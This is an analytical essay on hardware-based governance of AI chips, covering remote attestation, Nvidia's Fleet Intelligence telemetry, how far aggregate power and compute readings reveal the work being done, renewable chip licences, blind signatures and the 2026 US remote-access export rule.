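There will also be pressure to keep some of the rules secret. *Technical Options* explains that a developer who can study a classifier can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. One response is to hide how the classifier works, although that wouldn't suit agreements that depend on openness. Another is to update the classifier regularly and rerun it on old logs. This would help catch forbidden workloads that earlier versions missed, but a later government could also use it to search years of logs for work that was acceptable at the time.

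Petrie and colleagues prefer to preserve the spirit of the original idea by using the devices mainly for verification, with no forced updates. The processor could certify facts about a job but couldn't impose an outside authority's rules, although owners might still choose to bind themselves for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues argue that devices used only for verification would give states no new coercive power.

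This is an improvement, since a developer could refuse to produce a certificate and the chips would keep working. But the report acknowledges that a government could compel people to provide certificates. At present, a government that wants to ban a type of training has to send in experts who can understand the code, and the developer may be able to mislead them. With verification hardware in every data centre, it could require a certificate by law, which would be far easier even though its legal powers would be the same as before.

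### Checking that a sensor is missing

A no-access limit avoids these problems because the mechanism has no data to apply a content rule to. But the limit will not reassure anyone unless outsiders can check that the sensor is missing.

Remote attestation is the usual way to check what a distant computer is running. As the computer starts up, it calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware combines these fingerprints in a protected register. An outsider sends the chip a random number to rule out old answers, as in Petrie's licensing scheme. The chip signs the number and the register's contents with a key its manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature and compares the combined fingerprint with the one the published code should produce.

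A fingerprint of the software is useful evidence of a limit on what the mechanism reports, because it can show that a guarantee processor has loaded the published rules. It reveals much less about a limit on what the mechanism can see, since it can't show whether the chip contains an extra wire.

The software check also has gaps. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized incomplete measurements. A setting that changes how a program behaves can undermine the check if the fingerprint doesn't cover it. Publishing the source code doesn't help much unless others can compile it into exactly the same program.

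Gloria Z considers hardware the biggest problem. Users can't see how a manufacturer designed a chip, where its parts came from or what happened in the factory. If the manufacturer lets an auditor in, everyone else has to trust the auditor. The keys used to sign reports about chips come from a few companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Anyone who obtained the right key could sign a reassuring report about a chip they don't have.

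*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today, reported that American calls for location checks had led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denied having any. That may well be true, but its chip designs are largely secret, so the regulator had no easy way to confirm it.

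*Technical Options* suggests several ways to make a guarantee processor easier to trust. The designers could publish its circuits, and inspectors could compare them with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Some of the logic could run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Their uniform structure may make unexpected circuits easier to spot. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two of them agree. This would protect decisions from a hidden circuit in one maker's processor, but that circuit could still read data.

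Random scans work well against a sensor that is in every chip, because a single good scan should find it. They are less effective if somebody has modified only a few chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips contains a hidden sensor, the chance that *n* random scans all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 scans, that chance is about 5% if one chip in a hundred has the sensor, but 74% if only one in a thousand does. Random scanning is still a reasonable guard against scope expansion, since a government that wanted to enforce a general content rule would need the sensor in most chips.

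Open hardware is making progress. Gloria Z points to published designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that open designs have already reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. She admits that manufacturing is still quite opaque. OpenTitan and Caliptra are small security components, and nobody has published the design of a leading AI chip in the same way.

A meter is easiest to inspect if it is small and separate from the AI chip, but this also makes it easier for the owner to disconnect. *Technical Options* finds that building the mechanism deep into the chip would make tampering harder but would also make outside audits more difficult. Putting a meter where it best prevents cheating may therefore make it harder to reassure the owner about what it can observe.

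According to the same work, each of today's Nvidia AI chips reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small management processors. Some of them power a component that can access everything on the chip, including the memory. An inspector might therefore be able to confirm that a new meter had no connection to the data, but not that nothing else on the chip could read the data. *Technical Options* considers these existing processors especially promising for enforcing rules because of their access. If the manufacturer could reprogram them with a signed update, the no-access limit on the meter would protect much less than it appeared to.

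### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The same problem arises outside the chip, where other software may collect what the meter leaves out. Attestation doesn't automatically reveal such software, because it covers only the environment that an outsider asks about. Gloria Z gives the example of a server that runs approved software in one isolated environment and something else in another. A data centre with 10,000 chips that hid 1% of its computing this way could perform 10^24 FLOP in roughly 100 days. A monitoring program could go undetected in the same way.

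Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, shows how much a manufacturer can learn from ordinary maintenance data. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to keep their chips running reliably. It would track power, temperature, errors, memory bandwidth and how busy each chip was. Reuters reported that the software would also estimate a chip's location.

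The service is now generally available. A program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia says it collects only data about the machine and its condition. The program also sends signed evidence about the chip's firmware to another Nvidia service, which compares it with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia, which made the chip and certified its key, therefore also judges whether the chip is genuine.

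Most of these readings are totals, and the service doesn't request weights or prompts. But the totals can be linked to an organisation, because customers log in through an organisation's account. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains how customers can group their machines by data centre, state or country. By default, the service keeps the data for 365 days. The program can also read each machine's unique identifier and details of its network connections, according to Nvidia's documentation page *Usage*. The list Nvidia (2026) published with the code includes containers, the packages in which data centres often run their software.

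Suppose a government required a totals-only meter in every chip, and the owner also used Fleet Intelligence. The meter would not identify the owner, but Nvidia would have the owner's account, the rough location of the chips and up to a year of records showing when they were busy. An official who could obtain those records would have much of the information a customer rule requires. The records might also reveal something about the work itself, depending on how much can be inferred from totals.

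Nvidia has taken some sensible precautions. The program on the server is open source, so customers can check what it collects, and they can save a sample of the data to inspect. It also can't change settings on the machine. But the program runs with administrator rights, which on an ordinary server would let software read far more than temperatures and error messages. Only its code limits it to machine data, and customers have to check that code again whenever Nvidia releases a new version. They also can't tell from the published code what happens to the data once it reaches Nvidia's servers.

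The service was also voluntary at first, and an owner could stop sending data with a single command. Less than a year later, Nvidia made it part of its compulsory location checks for foreign cloud providers. This is closer to what Verfassungsblog called a safeguard rollback, because the software could already do what the new policy required and owners' main protection had been the option to refuse. It is not function creep in Koops's sense, since Nvidia announced the change publicly and Reuters had reported the location feature from the start.

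For now, Fleet Intelligence can observe but not enforce. Nvidia told Reuters that its chips have no kill switch and that its servers can't send commands back to them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explained that the company couldn't turn off a smuggled chip it found in China, but could probably work out how the chip got there.

That separation may not last. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. A chip would have to prove it had a licence before it could connect. If officials could base those licences on Nvidia's records, a chip whose meter measured only totals could still stop working because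 of who owned it.

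## What totals reveal about the work being done

Leaving a sensor out of a chip protects the owner's work only if nobody can deduce that work from the readings that remain. Household electricity meters also measure a total. An old meter gives the utility one number a month, which reveals little beyond how much to charge. A smart meter might record the total every 15 minutes, or 2,880 times a month, and the pattern shows when the residents get up, go out and go to bed. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes research that picks out individual appliances from a home's total consumption. Because few appliances switch on or off at the same moment, someone who knows how a particular model of washing machine draws power can usually find it in the readings.

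In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, an American appeals court, considered an Illinois city whose electricity utility recorded each home's total use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment because they reveal what happens inside a home. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted to run its grid and wasn't looking for crimes, but warned that its answer might change if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access to them. The ruling was about homes, and a data centre may not get the same protection, but it still shows that a meter that measures only a total can become much more intrusive just by measuring it more often.

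### How much a report can reveal

A meter report that can take *N* different values conveys at most log2(*N*) bits of information, however it is analyzed. Suppose a chip reports its operations once a month as a 40-bit number. If it counts in units of 10 billion FLOP, the number can go up to about 10^22 FLOP, several times what an H100 could perform in a month at full speed. Each report still conveys at most 40 bits, as much as five typed characters.

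Taking a 16-bit reading every second for 30 days produces 2,592,000 readings, or about 41 million bits. That is over a million times as much.

| Report from one chip | Most it can convey in 30 days |
|---|---|
| One 40-bit count a month | 40 bits |
| One 16-bit reading a day | 480 bits |
| One 16-bit reading an hour | 11,520 bits |
| One 16-bit reading every 15 minutes | 46,080 bits |
| One 16-bit reading a second | About 41 million bits |

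The ceiling is most reassuring for large secrets. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up about 10.7 trillion bits at two bytes each. If 100,000 chips each sent a 40-bit count once a month, they would take over 200,000 years to send that many bits, so nobody could reconstruct the weights from the counts. If the chips sent a reading every second, they would send that many bits in under three months. The ceiling would then no longer rule out extracting the weights, although the readings wouldn't necessarily make this possible, because most of them would repeat each other.

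Even a monthly report can carry enough information to show whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else, because that takes only log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The report reveals this only if the reported number varies with the kind of work.

The ceiling also has to cover the timing of messages. If an allowance in Petrie's licensing scheme lasted one second, the chip's requests for new licences would reveal as much as a reading every second.

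### Recognising a job from its readings

The best-known experiments on this used a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled themselves. Each job trained a neural network to handle images, language or graphs (sets of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule). The networks came from ten families, divided by size and version into 26 classes. Seven sensors on each chip recorded how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was used and free, two temperatures and the power draw.

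Several classification programs were tested on whether they could identify a job's class from one minute of readings from each chip, 540 per sensor. The best was right 93% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It used only 28 numbers summarising how much each sensor varied and which sensors rose and fell together, not the readings themselves. The programs mostly did worse with the first minute of a job, possibly because all jobs begin by loading data.

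*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised the accuracy to over 95% by using sensor data from the whole of each job. It divided each job into 100 equal periods and calculated the average or the variability of each sensor's readings in each period. Using 1,000 periods made little difference.

Writers on AI governance often cite the 95% figure, sometimes loosely. Ansari, for example, describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training from signals that include network bandwidth. But all the labelled jobs were AI training, so the programs never had to distinguish AI from other work, and none of the seven sensors measured network bandwidth. The actual result is more troubling for anyone worried about content rules, because it shows that seven simple readings can reveal which model a chip is training.

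The figure probably overstates how well the method works, though. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues divided the 19,481 chip recordings, rather than the jobs, between training and testing. A program could therefore have been trained on one chip's recording of a job and tested on another chip's recording of the same job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, adds that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers would use. It also warns that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

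Copos and Peisert used only a single power sensor on a rack of 36 computers. They ran 12 scientific programs and could identify some of them with a precision (the share of identifications that were correct) of up to 97%. Results were more modest for other programs when several jobs ran at once. Each program had the same input every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the power draw revealed anything about the data.

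### When the owner tries to hide

Nobody in these experiments tried to disguise their work. Ansari noted in April 2026 that there had been no systematic tests against deliberate evasion, but several have appeared since.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented 20 families of disguise and improved the program to detect them. When they left one family at a time out of the program's training and tested the program on it, detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest families, which were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the program worked.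 The program detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once.

Training is hard to hide because it takes more computation than running a model on the same text. To learn from a piece of text, a model first processes it as it would when answering a question. It then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. A developer can spread this extra computation out or mix it with other tasks, but can't avoid it.

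False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed training. The program misclassified about 3% of the readings from other work as training. A cloud company that checked 10,000 such readings would therefore wrongly flag about 300.

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because they include no weights or data. That description fits the readings, but whether a chip is training a model is a question about content, and a regulator could use the answer to enforce a content rule.

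In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, so they didn't need the chip's own readings. From five seconds of data, their program distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It missed the fourth more often until they added a test for the moment when training updates the weights.

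*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the reverse approach, in which a program learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It needed no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, disguised or not, and raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used one chip and a small model, and Kimpson found that an owner who could corrupt the initial recordings of permitted work could make the program miss hidden training without anyone noticing.

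This design is worrying because a government could use a monitor like Kimpson's to enforce a short list of approved tasks. When Kimpson left one legitimate kind of work out of the initial recordings, the monitor flagged all work of that kind. Such a monitor needs to measure only the current in a cable, whereas a guarantee processor that refuses every unsigned workload needs access to the chip's instructions.

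### Nvidia's mining limiter

Copos and Peisert hoped to catch people misusing research computers, such as the researchers who mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine. In 2021 Nvidia went further and tried to restrict mining automatically. Miners earn digital coins by running repetitive calculations, and they were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that the driver for the new RTX 3060, the software that operates the card, would check for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and halve the mining speed if it found them. Cards already sold would keep their full speed.

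This was a content rule, because it penalised one kind of task and left others alone. The limiter worked without information about who owned the card or what they planned to do with the coins. It shows that a manufacturer can make an ordinary consumer product recognise a kind of task and restrict it. It is an imperfect precedent for a totals-only chip, though, since a driver handles the programs that a card runs and could inspect them directly.

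Nvidia announced the limiter in mid-February, and bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported on 16 March that people had bypassed it using a driver Nvidia itself had released. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quoted the company's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but too late to stop people sharing copies.

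The rule was also very narrow, because the limiter recognised one algorithm and miners could switch to another. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* described a test in which the card still earned about $6.50 a day from other coins. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

The miners could defeat the limiter largely because they controlled the software on their own cards. A cloud customer has less control over rented chips, so a similar limiter in a data centre might last longer.

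### Coarser readings, rounding and noise

A meter that reports less often reveals less, but how much less depends on what else it measures. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in simulations of a single power meter on a whole building. A cluster training a model alternates between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so its power draw rises and falls rhythmically. Two or more readings a second were enough to detect this rhythm in well over 90% of five-minute samples, provided that each reading was an average over half a second or less. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one every two seconds.

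Even one reading a second can reveal the work being done. Rahman and Tajdari had 98.2% accuracy at that rate because they had nine signals from every chip. Weiss and colleagues needed only 100 averages per sensor for a whole job, so each average would cover six minutes of a ten-hour job.

A regulator who knew only a cluster's total operations and total traffic between servers for the month might be able to tell whether it was used mainly for training or inference. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, training sent at least 200,000 times as much data between servers as text generation did. Both totals are ordinary quantities for a totals-only design to measure. Counting operations separately by precision would reveal more, because AI work tends to use lower precision than most scientific computing, as *Governing Through the Cloud* notes.

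Power is an awkward choice for a totals-only meter, because it may reveal the kind of work more reliably than the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation compatible with a given power record. But Kimpson and colleagues say total energy constrains the amount only weakly if the owner is cheating. For a quantity rule, an operation counter would measure the amount better and reveal less about the kind of work.

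The main drawback of infrequent reports is delay. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold in about three days, so a monthly report might arrive nearly four weeks too late. A chip that enforces its own limit avoids this problem because it can check its count constantly and still report only once a month. The reporting interval should be built into the circuit, though, because if the meter stores a reading every second and the firmware withholds most of the readings, the protection is only a policy limit.

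Rounding reduces the detail in each report, but owners can exploit it. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month. Suppose each chip rounds its monthly count to the nearest 10^20. An owner could stop each chip just before the count rounds up and hide almost 5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip. Across 100,000 chips, that comes to nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, about half the EU threshold. The simplest solution is for the meter to carry the unreported remainder over to the next month, so the owner can't hide that much every month.

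Random noise works better for large clusters. If each of those chips added a random error of about 10^20 FLOP to its count, the work done by any one chip could be known only to within about 10%. But the errors would largely cancel out in the total. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total for *n* chips is √*n* times the error for one, so for 100,000 chips it would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of their combined work. The meter would have to generate the noise itself, since an owner who controlled the noise could use it to hide computation.

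Noise is much less effective at hiding a pattern that repeats. Averaging 100 noisy readings of the same thing reduces the error to a tenth, and a training run may repeat its cycle millions of times. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, noise of about 0.5% of the average reading was far too weak to hide the cycle. A meter that added fresh noise each time an official requested the same monthly count would have a similar weakness, so it should generate the noise once and reuse it.

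### Subjects and opinions

A regulator could therefore use sufficiently detailed totals to enforce some rules about what chips compute, such as a ban on training, on mining a particular cryptocurrency or on non-AI work, although it would make mistakes and some people would evade the rules. If it had recordings of a particular model to compare with, it might also be able to tell from the totals that a chip was training that model.

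They are a very poor guide to the subject of the data. For a standard language model, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, 2 to process the text and 4 to work backwards. A model with 10 billion weights that learns from a trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The number of operations in a training run is the same whether the text consists of medical journals or political speeches. The traffic between chips doesn't depend on the subject either, because the chips exchange one gradient for every weight. If two training runs use the same program on the same amount of text, their operation counts will match, and no analysis of those counts could reveal which run used a banned novelist's books.

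In some cases, however, the type of model can hint at the subject. The MIT jobs included two networks, SchNet and DimeNet, that researchers designed for modelling molecules, so a program that recognises them also reveals that the work is probably chemistry. This could matter for a rule about chemical or biological research, but it would be little help with a rule about opinions, because people use the same kinds of language model for every subject.

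Power draw can also reveal slightly more about the data than an operation count does. The electricity a circuit uses depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered weights from physical signals such as magnetic fields. They also cite work that reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model had processed it. Some models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, chosen according to the token. A record of those choices is far more detailed than a total, but a meter that counted each sub-network's operations separately, many times a second, would start to resemble one. The protection therefore depends on adding up the measurements before anyone can read them.

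None of the classification experiments tested whether power readings differ between two runs of the same model on different subjects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check compliance between states that doesn't rely on such differences. Power sensors would help confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing. To check what the work was, inspectors would repeat parts of it on trusted chips, which would require the model, the data and the code. The paper also recommends vetting the sensors extensively and restricting what they can do.

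A government that wanted to suppress certain opinions would get very little help from an operation count. But totals could help it enforce a ban on training without a permit, and officials could refuse permits to applicants whose opinions they disliked.

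## How customer rules can be enforced without observing customers

Officials can enforce customer rules by refusing to renew a chip's licence. They can identify the customer from the licence application, so they don't need a sensor on the chip to do it. The chip checks only whether a valid permission has arrived.

### How a renewable licence works

In this field, "licence" can mean either an export licence, which is legal permission to ship goods, or a renewable licence, which is a small signed file that a chip reads. O'Gara and colleagues give Intel On Demand as a commercial example of signed licences, which customers must buy to unlock certain functions of their chips.

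Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple design for AI chips known as offline licensing. Each chip has a unique device ID that is very hard to change. The owner sends the ID to a regulator, perhaps by email or through a website. If the regulator approves, it signs a file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip then goes through the following steps:

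1. When it starts up, it confirms that its firmware comes from the manufacturer and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If everything matches, it records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
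4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the rising numbers prevent anyone from using the same licence twice. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

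The chip measures only its own clock cycles, and nothing in the file identifies a person, a model or a task, so this is a totals-only design. Petrie expected it to be easier to build than Nvidia's mining limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. He thought a firmware update might bring it to existing chips within a year, but two years later Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

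The chip stops unless someone keeps giving it permission to continue. Petrie, describing his later design with thousands of security blocks, explains that this is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. This is a sensible answer to smuggling, but it also lets an issuer disable anyone's chips by not renewing permission.

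### Choosing whom to refuse

Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 chips to a company that later displeases the government. The manufacturer's records show which device IDs it shipped to which buyer, and a government can usually order it to hand them over. The issuer looks up the company's IDs and leaves them out of the next batch of licences. Within about six days the company's chips stop working, while identical chips in the building next door keep running.

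The issuer might not need the sales records. Petrie suggests that it could ask licence applicants for the owner's identity, the location of the chips and the purpose of the work. These questions are optional in his design, but a later government could make them compulsory by changing the form, without modifying the chips. It could also enforce a content rule by attaching conditions to renewal, such as a chance to inspect the training data.

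In the security-block design, the chip sends out a random number instead of a device ID. The number contains no information about the owner, but the owner still has to get it to the issuer. An issuer that answered every request without asking who sent it would also renew licences for smuggled chips. A scheme meant to stop smuggling therefore needs some way to identify who is asking.

Customers who rent chips are harder to single out, because the sales records show only who bought the hardware. The issuer couldn't cut off one of these customers without cutting off the cloud company's chips, but it could tell the cloud company to drop the customer or lose its renewals.

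Petrie doesn't specify who should issue the licences. He suggests that it probably shouldn't be the chip manufacturers, partly because they might avoid refusing licences for fear of bad publicity. That reluctance would be a drawback for the regulator, but it would give some protection to customers who fear the regulator.

Both of his designs raise the possibility of requiring several parties to sign each licence, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge it. This affects refusals too. If a licence needs *k* signatures from a group of *n* issuers, a thief must steal *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 issuers can block a customer by not signing. With five issuers, the numbers are:

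| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Issuers needed to block a customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier for issuers to block approval by refusing to sign. Requiring three out of five is a reasonable compromise if the issuers are independent of each other, but it would achieve little if one government could give orders to all five.

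Shorter licences also give customers less time to challenge a refusal in court. A customer with a year's allowance has a year to do so, while one with a six-day allowance may go out of business before the first hearing. Petrie's example licence would last about six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second, so a year's use would take about 63 of them. An owner could save up licences as insurance against a refusal, but Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack because it would let owners keep working after a regulator had halted approvals. He suggests regulators could demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

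In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing operating licences. They don't expect states to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to give countries that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. To use it, a bloc would only need to know which chips belonged to the other side.

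### Caps that need no renewal

A fixed cap is a limit set at the factory, such as the bandwidth between pods or the membership of a Fixed Set, that the chip applies for the rest of its life. The chip needs no approval from an issuer after the sale, so nobody can switch off a chosen customer's chips by withholding approval.

Aarne and Petrie point out that if every chip enforced the same fixed safety rules, smuggled chips would still follow them, so the authorities would have less reason to track who owns each chip.

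The cap should limit a speed or the size of a cluster. If it limited the total operations a chip could perform over its lifetime, the chip would eventually reach the limit, and the owner would need someone's permission to reset it. A chip could refill its own allowance every month, but only if it had a clock the owner couldn't tamper with.

Under a fixed cap, a stolen chip works as well as a legitimate one. The cap can enforce a quantity rule, but it can't keep chips away from particular buyers, which is what export controls are mostly for. Regulators also can't tighten it when better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous, or relax it for a laboratory with a good reason to exceed it.

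A compromise would be to let every chip run up to the cap without permission and require a licence only to go beyond it. If the issuer refused, the customer could still use the chips in small clusters but not in a large one. Like the exemption for small clusters that Petrie and colleagues suggest, this would protect a university laboratory but leave a company training the largest models dependent on the issuer. It would work only if nobody could lower the basic cap. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap that a regulator can adjust, which would bring the problem back if the regulator could reduce one customer's cap to a single chip.

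### Blind signatures

If chips do need renewals, cryptography can hide some information from the issuer. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing it. He wanted to create digital money that a bank could authenticate but not trace. A physical equivalent is putting a document in an envelope lined with carbon paper and having the bank sign the outside.

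Chaum's method works with RSA, a widely used signature system. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Its signature on a message *m* is the remainder when *m*^*d* is divided by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and dividing by *n*; the remainder is *m* if the signature is valid.

The chip's owner hides *m* by choosing a random number *r* and sending the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*. The issuer signs this and returns *m*^*d* × *r*. The owner divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, an ordinary signature on a message the issuer never saw.

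For example, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose the owner wants a signature on 5 and chooses *r* = 2. The owner calculates 5 × 2^3 = 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7^7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The owner divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. To check it, the chip calculates 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the same numbers could have come from a different message with a different *r*. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the message first to prevent forgeries.

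In a chip licence, *m* could be a fingerprint computed from the chip's device ID and a fresh random number. The chip would accept only a signature on its own fingerprint, so the owner couldn't share one licence among many chips. The issuer couldn't read the size of the allowance, so it would need a separate key for each size.

This would stop the issuer from using its licensing records to work out which chips were busy and when, or from cutting off only the chips in a particular building. It wouldn't protect a customer from being cut off completely, because the customer would still have to ask the issuer for a signature, and the issuer could refuse.

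If customers could request licences anonymously, smugglers could too. Petrie expects that a regulator will stop licensing chips it finds missing during an inspection, but with blind signatures the regulator couldn't tell which requests were for those chips. An approved company could also pass licences to smugglers, and the issuer couldn't tell from the signatures where the licences ended up.

More advanced cryptography could let owners prove that they belong to an approved group without revealing which member they are. The issuer would check each owner's identity only when the owner joined the group. After that, it would have to serve every member or none, which comes closer to removing its power to refuse particular owners. However, regulators would probably insist on being able to expel members caught smuggling, and they could then use the same power to expel anyone else.

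### The American remote-access rule

The United States already has a rule that combines a quantity with a customer's identity, and it doesn't rely on chip mechanisms. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy advanced AI chips could often rent them in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers US export controls, concluded that export rules didn't cover cloud computing capacity. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014.

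Many people saw this as a loophole. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reported that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access through cloud services. The bureau's own rule, which took effect on 19 November, applies to transfers of the hardware and takes account of who will use it remotely.

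Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs an export licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of those places.

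The rule applies worldwide and continues to apply after the original sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator may need a licence even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

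The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that officials will review applications case by case. It requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same kind of threat.

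The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule tightens checks on factories that make or package chips for designers in countries that face a licence requirement, and it repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

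An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

About 2,400 of the older A100s would reach the threshold, as would 300 of the chips in a GB200 system. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is well above what most university laboratories use but far below a frontier cluster.

Despite the precise number, only one element of § 744.24 is a quantity rule:

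| What someone must establish | Kind of rule | Where the information could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Quantity | A list of chips, or a meter that checks it |
| The customer or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or an embargoed country | Customer | Contracts, company registers and ownership records |
| The work is not a commercial recommender system | Content | The customer's account of its work, or an inspection |

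Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 800 H100s, or 12.64 million TPP, to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. That is over the threshold, so the rule applies. If the parent sold the Singapore company to a Japanese one, the rule would no longer apply, although every reading from the chips would stay the same. A meter could confirm the number of chips, but whether the rule applies would still depend on who owns the customer, which is recorded in a share register.

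The rule also adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rented 400 H100s to the company in Singapore would each be below the threshold, at 6.32 million TPP, but would exceed it together if they were linked. A traffic meter could show how much data passed between the sites, but someone would still have to decide whether the operator was running them as one. The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

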